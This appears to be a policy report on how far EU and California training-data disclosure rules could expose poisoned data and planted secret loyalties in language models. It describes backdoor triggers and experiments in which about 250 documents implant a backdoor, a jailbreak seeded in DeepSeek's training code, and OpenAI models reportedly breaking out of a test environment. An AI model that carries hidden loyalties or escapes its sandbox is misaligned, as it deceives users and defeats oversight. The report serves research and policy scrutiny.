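# What training-data disclosure can and cannot reveal about poisoned or loyalty-inducing data

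## What are poisoned data, loyalty-inducing data and training-data disclosure?

Training-data disclosure is an AI developer's release of information about the data used to train a model. The information can be a general description on the company's website or the dataset itself. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) name data quality, privacy and copyright as the main concerns behind calls for disclosure. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary. The EU version, required by Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, is called the training-content summary.

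A separate concern is tampering, in which someone adds text to a model's training data to give the model a behaviour that its users don't know about. Experiments suggest that a few hundred documents may be enough. The behaviour can be crude, such as producing nonsense whenever an odd phrase appears, or it can be a standing tendency to favour one company, politician or government. It is unclear how much a published summary, or even a copy of the whole dataset, would reveal about such data.

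### How training data turns into behaviour

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. The model learns from examples rather than following rules that programmers write for its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

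In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the examples are mostly web-scale text. The model reads this text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. At each position it gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The algorithm computes a loss, L = −log p, which is large when that probability was low, and then moves every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

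w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Trillions of such predictions produce a model that can continue almost any kind of text. The formula doesn't include who wrote a document or why, so a page that someone planted changes the weights by the same rule as an encyclopaedia article.

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, often pairs of a request and a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers also rely increasingly on synthetic data, which is training data written by another AI model. One open recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), has eight post-training stages,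 from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the tasks and the scoring rule matter as much as any stored document, so a list of texts would not fully describe what the model learned from.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model whose developers released the data along with the weights. They pretrained it on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and practice problems, then on 50 to 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training data, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the same procedure, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning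 examples and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One category in that list, labelled "hardcoded", has 69 examples, which one employee could write in an afternoon.

A trained model's weights contain no index of the documents used to train it. Models do memorise some passages, but Shen and colleagues note that even determined attempts at extraction do not recover everything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that security tools can flag a change to the code of ordinary software, but poisoned examples leave no obvious traces in the finished system. A document about the data describes what went into training, but finding out how the model behaves requires examining the model itself. The dataset also does not completely determine that behaviour, since a developer can give some examples more weight than others. Shen and colleagues make this point about bias, noting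 that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

To illustrate scale, this report uses a hypothetical dataset, the example corpus, with 15 trillion tokens in 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Its size is close to that of real datasets. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and the public web dataset FineWeb has 15 trillion, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). FineWeb's multilingual sister dataset, FineWeb-2, is a reasonable guide to document length. It has roughly 3 trillion tokens in 5 billion documents, or about 600 tokens each, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

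### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to give a model a behaviour that its developer or users did not agree to. The definition includes users because if a chief executive orders the tampering, the developer has in some sense agreed to it, but the people who rely on the model have not.

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a nonsense string, an ordinary phrase, or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes two aims of an attacker who wants a backdoor. The model should answer as well as a clean model would when the input lacks the trigger, and give the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is added to the same input. The first aim makes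 backdoors hard to find, because a tester who does not know the trigger will see the model behave normally.

### Secret loyalties

Only some hidden behaviours benefit a particular actor. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful party.

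Forethought, a research institute, summarises the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* and adds the condition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. This makes some real cases hard to classify. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted the views of Elon Musk, whose company built it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If that is true, the model had an undisclosed bias towards one person but not a secret loyalty under this condition, and outside observers could not have told the difference from its answers alone.

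The definition also excludes openly declared loyalties. Developers commonly publish a specification of how their model should behave, which may well include an instruction to put the company's rules first. Kwon and colleagues think market pressure, governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such loyalties, because people can read about them and object.

Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty applies, from only when a fixed trigger appears to any context in which the model judges that it has an opportunity to help the principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model then does, from one pre-specified act to whatever it judges most useful. A model that inserts a known flaw into software when it sees a password is narrow in both respects and has an ordinary backdoor. A loyalty is broad in both respects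 if the model assesses every conversation for its bearing on the principal's interests and chooses when and how to act. Mixed cases are possible, such as a password that unlocks open-ended service to the principal.

How soon models could have the broad kind of loyalty is a matter of judgement. Kwon and colleagues report that developers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties evade audits that only question the model. Banerjee and Aarne held that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for a principal across many situations, but might soon gain both. They also held that the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could produce strategic behaviour in a more capable one.

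Loyalty-inducing data is training data that gives a model a secret loyalty. Data fits this definition because of its effect on the model, even if no document names the principal or looks suspicious to a reader.

### Who can tamper with the data

An outsider has no access to the developer's systems but can put text where the developer will collect it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher with the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Outsiders cannot control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. They mostly reach pretraining data, but where a company trains on user ratings, they can also prompt a model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

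Contractors and data vendors have more direct access to training data than outsiders do. They write examples, label answers and sell whole collections, and developers can rely heavily on data from other organisations. About 70% of the pretraining corpus in *Motif 3* (2026), some 12.5 trillion tokens in all, came from collections released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned them, but a developer in this position who discloses its training data is largely describing what someone else assembled. Attackers can also poison data indirectly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who tampers with the environment in which a model carries out practice tasks. The developer records the results and trains on them, so the poisoned data enters training without the attacker touching the training pipeline.

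Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning it generally requires inside access. They also suspect, though they offer no measurements, that companies vet this data less carefully than they vet web data. An insider can edit the files directly, or study the filters and write examples that pass them. Engineers have direct access to the files, and executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

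Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, while Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* says that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee, and because Forethought focuses on seizures of power, for which a company's leaders are unusually well placed.

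For disclosure, the most important difference between these attackers is how much influence they have over what the developer publishes. An outsider has none, and an honest developer may list the poisoned website without knowing it is poisoned. A vendor can give a false account of its data, which the developer may then repeat in its own disclosure. A senior insider may control both the training file and the document that should mention it.

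### What a developer can disclose

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over. Their first level is documentation, and their second is some form of access to the data.

| Level | What the developer provides | Applied to the example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, types of source, processing steps; whether there is synthetic, personal or copyrighted material | A few pages about 15 trillion tokens |
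| 1b. Supply chain | How and from whom the data came: licences, vendors, contracts, data workers | Names and terms, but no documents |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the dataset | One answer per document asked about |
| 2b. Subset access | Some of the data, or the prompts that generated synthetic data | With a million documents, one in 15,000 |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more components of training | Up to 15 billion documents |

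In a membership query (level 2a), a checker asks whether a document is in the training data, but the answer depends on what counts as the same document. A paraphrase or translation may carry the same content and still fail a search for matching words. Full access applies only to the components it covers. A developer could open its whole pretraining corpus and withhold every fine-tuning example, which would leave out the files that an insider is best placed to poison.

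Shen and colleagues arrived at these levels by matching disclosures to purposes. The purposes include personal information, data quality, copyright, the validity of tests and the treatment of data workers, with a few others in an appendix, but not the detection of deliberate tampering. Even for the purposes they cover, they find that the law often requires less disclosure than the purpose needs. For example, no current policy requires membership access.

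Cryptography may offer a way to check claims about a dataset without handing it over. A developer could publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them, and later give a proof of training data, which convinces a checker that the stated data produced the model. Shen and colleagues list this as a direction for research, but note that such methods depend on exact text, so even a trivial change makes a passage count as a different one.

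### True, complete, harmless

Anyone who uses a disclosure to check for tampering needs to find out whether the developer describes the declared data truthfully, whether any data is missing from the disclosure, and whether the data is harmful. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The first two correspond roughly to what Shen and colleagues call precision and recall. Let D be the data the developer declares and U the data it used. Precision is the share of the declared data that the developer used, |D ∩ U| / |D|. Recall is the share of the used data that the developer declared, |D ∩ U| / |U|. Truthfulness requires a little more than precision, since a developer can declare a file it used but misdescribe the contents. A checker who holds the declared data can test precision by comparing the probability the model assigns to that data with the probability it assigns to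 text it wasn't trained on. Recall is much harder to verify, because the checker has to know what to look for.

Suppose an insider trains a model on the example corpus plus 250 undeclared documents, a number that has been enough in experiments to plant a backdoor. The disclosure's precision is 100%, and its recall is 15,000,000,000 divided by 15,000,000,250, or about 99.9999983%. Despite these scores, the disclosure omits the only documents that matter for finding the backdoor, so percentages cannot establish completeness for this purpose.

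A truthful and complete disclosure does not show that the data is harmless. If an outsider planted the 250 documents on the open web and the developer unknowingly collected them, such a disclosure would include them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that dataset documentation, signatures and records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a system behaves safely. A gap in a disclosure is also weak evidence of poisoning, because developers have ordinary reasons to leave things out, such as trade secrets and the fear of copyright suits.

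## What must developers publish in the EU and California, and what have they published?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can serve many different tasks, and include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued on 24 July 2025, which also contains 34 paragraphs of guidance. The requirement also applies to models released under an open-source licence.

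### The EU template

In the first part of the template, developers identify the company, the model, the date it reached the EU market, and any earlier model they built it from. For each kind of content (text, images, audio, video), they tick one of three size bands. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The example corpus, at 15 trillion tokens, falls in the top band, and so would a corpus ten times as large. Developers also describe the types of content and the languages, and give the month they last collected data. They don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

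The second part deals with the sources, which the template divides by origin.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, and how it chose the part it used | Names of smaller datasets, which need only a general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | The licensors and the works |
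| Other private datasets | Names, if the public already knows of them | Names of all the others, which need only a general description |
| Crawled web pages | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on chats with the model or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used and how it chose it |
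| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market; some information about any others | The prompts and the resulting text |
| Other sources | A narrative description, for example of examples that contractors labelled | Contractors' names and the number of examples |

Two of these rows have numerical cut-offs. A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If 10 trillion of the example corpus's 15 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the developer would have to name any dataset above 300 billion tokens, or 300 million documents, and could cover the smaller ones in a general description. It may not split a dataset to get below the cut-off. For crawled pages, the developer ranks internet domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%, so a company that crawled a million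 domains would list 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. This would be a limited kind of membership query, about whole sites instead of individual documents.

The guidance is less clear than the form about the domain list. Two of its paragraphs refer to a summary of domains in "summarised narrative form", which sounds like a description. The form and a footnote call for the domain names themselves, and the form suggests a downloadable file. Companies have since filled in this field with descriptions.

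The disclosure covers data from all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. It excludes text supplied to a model only during use, such as search results, unless the model is trained on it. Post-training data has no separate field, so developers spread it across several rows. Feedback from another AI model goes under synthetic data, while human feedback and commissioned examples go in the category for other sources. No field covers the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning.

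In the last part, on data processing, developers describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. They don't have to describe how they selected data to make the model more capable.

Developers must publish a summary on their website and wherever else they distribute the model, by the day it goes on the market. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary. One summary can cover several models if their entries would be identical. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added and names the original model, so a reader may need several summaries to trace one product's training data. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027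 to publish a summary and may leave gaps if they justify them.

### California's twelve items

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 or AB 2013, is much shorter. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post documentation about its training data, even if the system is free. The duty reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items:

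1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels if the data has labels and its general characteristics if not;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
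7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

Some of these items go further than the EU template, at least as written. A developer with licensed data can tick a box in the EU, but in California it has to give the "sources or owners". The statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, so it is unclear whether the developer must name a vendor or can just write "commercial partners". The twelfth item, on synthetic data, may be narrow. The law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics.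 A developer might argue that this does not cover a model writing answers from a one-line instruction.

AB 2013 counts fine-tuning, testing and validation as training, so it covers at least part of post-training. Developers must post the documentation again before each substantial modification. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in national airspace, and systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that are available only to a federal entity. The third exemption matters here because a secret loyalty in a military model would be serious, yet the developer wouldn't have to publish even a general description of the model's training data.

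### The purposes of the two laws

The European Commission lists five groups that the EU summary should serve. Copyright holders can use it to find out whether a developer may have used their work. It can help individuals with their data-protection and consumer rights. Companies that build on a model can judge how diverse its data is and correct for discrimination. Researchers can study the model's limits and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". Customers and competitors can see whether a developer trained on user data or on another company's model.

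The list does not include detecting deliberate tampering. A security researcher could cite the phrase about risks and harms, which is broad enough to include it, but none of the template's fields is designed for that purpose. The field on illegal content is about material the model might reproduce, such as terrorist propaganda, but a poisoned document can be legal.

AB 2013 has no purpose clause, and security appears only in its exemptions. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes an aim of letting people "compare competing systems and services" or take measures against a system's shortcomings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California has defended the summaries in court as information that helps people compare systems and trace possible biases. A backdoor is a shortcoming, but people would need to know about it before taking measures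 against it.

It would therefore be unfair to call either law a failed defence against poisoning, since its drafters had other aims.

### What the AI Office can obtain in confidence

Besides the public summary, Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, this documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and what measures it took to detect unsuitable sources. That last item is the closest the EU rules on training data come to requiring developers to report whether they checked for poisoned data, and the information stays confidential. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act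 calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the market.

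The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 to assess and reduce that risk. Questions about insider tampering would fit better there than under the copyright-focused Article 53. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. The whistleblower channel may matter more for secret loyalties than any document, because an employee who saw someone add a strange file could report it without knowing what the file does.

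These powers go well beyond the public summary, but the technical documentation is still the developer's own account, and Annex XI requires a description of the data, not a copy. It is unclear whether the Office could use an Article 91 request to demand a whole dataset. A model evaluation doesn't rely on the developer's account, but it examines the model's behaviour and cannot by itself confirm what the developer trained it on.

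The Office can also have a power and still learn of a problem too late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 recounts. AB 2013 only requires developers to post documentation on a website and creates no confidential channel.

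### Enforcement in the EU and the lawsuit in California

The duty to publish a training-content summary in the EU began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but didn't change the dates for training-content summaries. The AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by a research group at Trinity College Dublin. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

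In California, the main dispute is whether AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI, Grok's developer, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

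On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). On the early record, he treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which US courts let governments regulate more freely than political speech. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026: *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief on the other side, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give consumers accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

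The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. In the meantime, the law remains in force and the lower court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open.

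### What the companies have published

Large developers were slow to publish in the EU. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Most of the big companies' summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July, although the first of those models went on the EU market in November 2025. By September, at least the timing had improved. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model's release.

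The template requires the most detail about web sources, and the companies provide much less there than it requires. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a web archive released in dated versions, but doesn't say which versions it used. In the field for domain names, it lists categories, including patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". Google names no datasets or domains. Where the template requires a list of large public datasets, Google writes that its data comes from sectors "such as educational, government, legal, and research", and it gives nearly the same answer for domains.

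In early August, AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had said which websites it crawled. The lab had searched Anthropic's summary for signs of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and found nothing about scraped domains. The form requires a list of domains, and the European Commission tells copyright holders on a separate guidance page that they will get one. That seems to leave companies with only a weak defence for giving categories instead, based on the words "summarised narrative form" in the Commission's guidance.

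The entries on post-training are even shorter. Google says that its post-training data included instruction-tuning data (examples of requests with good answers), reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. It also lists chats from its Gemini apps, private datasets on subjects such as mathematics, and data it acquires in the course of business or directly from its workforce. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks. Its one example is material produced by experienced professionals that represents real office work. Neither company names a vendor or says how many training examples it used.

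OpenAI ticks "no" for training GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model and "yes" for training it on data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Both answers can be true, since the model had no users before its release. But someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI trained the model on no user data.

The companies are somewhat more specific about synthetic data. OpenAI names three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and says it also used unnamed specialised models, both its own and other companies'. It says these models may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other uses. Google says it relied on "the externally available Gemini 3 family", the same family the summary describes, so some of these models apparently learned from others in the group. It adds that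 it "may" also use fine-tuned internal models, which leaves unclear whether it did.

The AI Accountability Lab found similarly hedged wording elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a given method to filter illegal content. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok listed no measures against child sexual abuse material. Anthropic does better than Google in publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences.

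The California documents contain less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no source or owner. Popular AI notes that xAI's disclosure also keeps to broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to post disclosures, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model theirs on these. If that happens, the first companies to comply will in effect have defined "high-level", unless California objects.

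OpenAI's two documents also seem inconsistent. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it started collecting training data in about 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it says its web crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, a period that begins more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the earlier date referring to the age of the pages or to a crawl that someone else carried out. The documents don't give the public enough information to resolve even this simple question about a date.

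### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, two researchers at the AI Accountability Lab and one at Mozilla, carried out the most systematic assessment of the EU summaries. They chose six qualities from earlier research on what makes technical documentation good and grouped them into two scores. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension, and reflects whether a reader could act on the information, for instance by asserting a copyright.

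They then broke the template into 242 checks. The general information section has 54 of these, the crawled data section 46, and the user data section 14. The sections on synthetic data and other sources, which cover most post-training data, have 28 between them. Another 30 concern the document as a whole, such as whether people can find it.

By August 2026 the lab had found 39 summaries. Their average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. By early December it had found 80 and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary and had none, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The lab calls that list preliminary, and some cases are debatable because the rules allow related models to share a summary. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be legitimate if Sol is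 a modified version of Luna.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
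| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The five companies at the centre of public debate received similar scores. The best grades went to smaller European developers such as Pleias, a French company, and to the public-minded Swiss AI Initiative. Their results show that a developer can fill in the template in detail, so the template alone doesn't explain why the larger companies' answers are vague. Giving detail may be easier for the smaller developers because they have less of a commercial lead to protect.

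Even good summaries are hard to find. There is no official register, and the AI Accountability Lab found some summaries only by accident. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

The grades measure the quality of the documents. Correctness is one of the six qualities, but for most of these models outsiders can check an entry only against public information. A clear, detailed but false entry could still get a high grade.

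### Who checks the answers, and the trade-secret objection

Shen and colleagues argue that nobody checks whether developers' disclosures are accurate. The official texts largely support this. The European Commission says that developers should report in good faith, and that the AI Office may verify whether they have filled in the template correctly but will not check whether they used specific content. The Office could find contradictions by comparing a summary with the confidential technical documentation, but this would not reveal anything omitted from both.

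AB 2013 requires no audit and sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably have to enforce the law through its Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. It would be easy to bring such a case against a company that posts nothing, but to prove that a posted summary is false, the state would need evidence about the data from another source.

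Lawsuits are one place where such evidence can emerge. In a copyright case against Meta, the company had identified only nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs knew which works to ask about, but someone looking for poisoned data would not. Meta also made that disclosure under court supervision, with opponents who had every reason to dispute it, so it got much more scrutiny than a web page that nobody contests.

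Developers reply that more detail would destroy the value of their data. In its complaint, xAI called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The argument has some merit, because developers compete partly on how they select and mix data, and a competitor could easily copy a good source list.

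California answers that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the campaign group CAIDP, objects to xAI's claim of ownership, pointing out that xAI obtained personal data and copyrighted works from other people and now treats information about them as its own secret. This objection is stronger for scraped web pages than for examples that a company paid experts to write.

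The Commission's template requires different levels of detail for different sources. Developers must disclose the most about public datasets, which rivals can download anyway, and the least about licensed and privately made data. This compromise is defensible for copyright purposes, since licensors already know about their own contracts, but it gives the public the least detail about the data that the fewest outsiders have read.

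Trade secrecy is an argument against publication, but a much weaker one against confidential inspection by a regulator that must protect what it receives. The EU already uses confidential inspection for technical documentation. Neither the EU rules nor AB 2013 routinely gives anyone outside the company access to the training data itself.

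## How much data does it take to implant a behaviour?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. They tried to implant four behaviours: producing gibberish, leaking text from the prompt, complying with harmful requests, and expressing planted beliefs. All except compliance with harmful requests survived post-training, and gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

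Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that, for simple behaviours, the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. If share were what mattered, larger datasets would be safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents. In the example corpus, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, or 15 million documents, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

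### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The researchers trained the other half, all from the two smaller sizes, on either half or twice that amount, to vary the clean data without changing the model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained three models with different random seeds for each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and poison dose.

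The behaviour was a simple backdoor. The model was supposed to write normally, but produce gibberish after a nonsense trigger. To measure gibberish automatically, the researchers used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the two perplexities. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a sign that the text had noticeably degraded.

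The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of each dataset. Its perplexity figures are approximate and come from charts that Anthropic published alongside the study, which Anthropic researchers co-wrote.

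| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, but the attack didn't get weaker. The runs with half or twice the data show the same pattern. In Anthropic's charts, the backdoor usually appears once a model has trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it has trained on by then.

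### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, since the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an openly available 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

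They also tested three Pythia checkpoints, from early, midway and near the end of pretraining. The latest had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches of purely poisoned data, so more clean training beforehand gave no protection.

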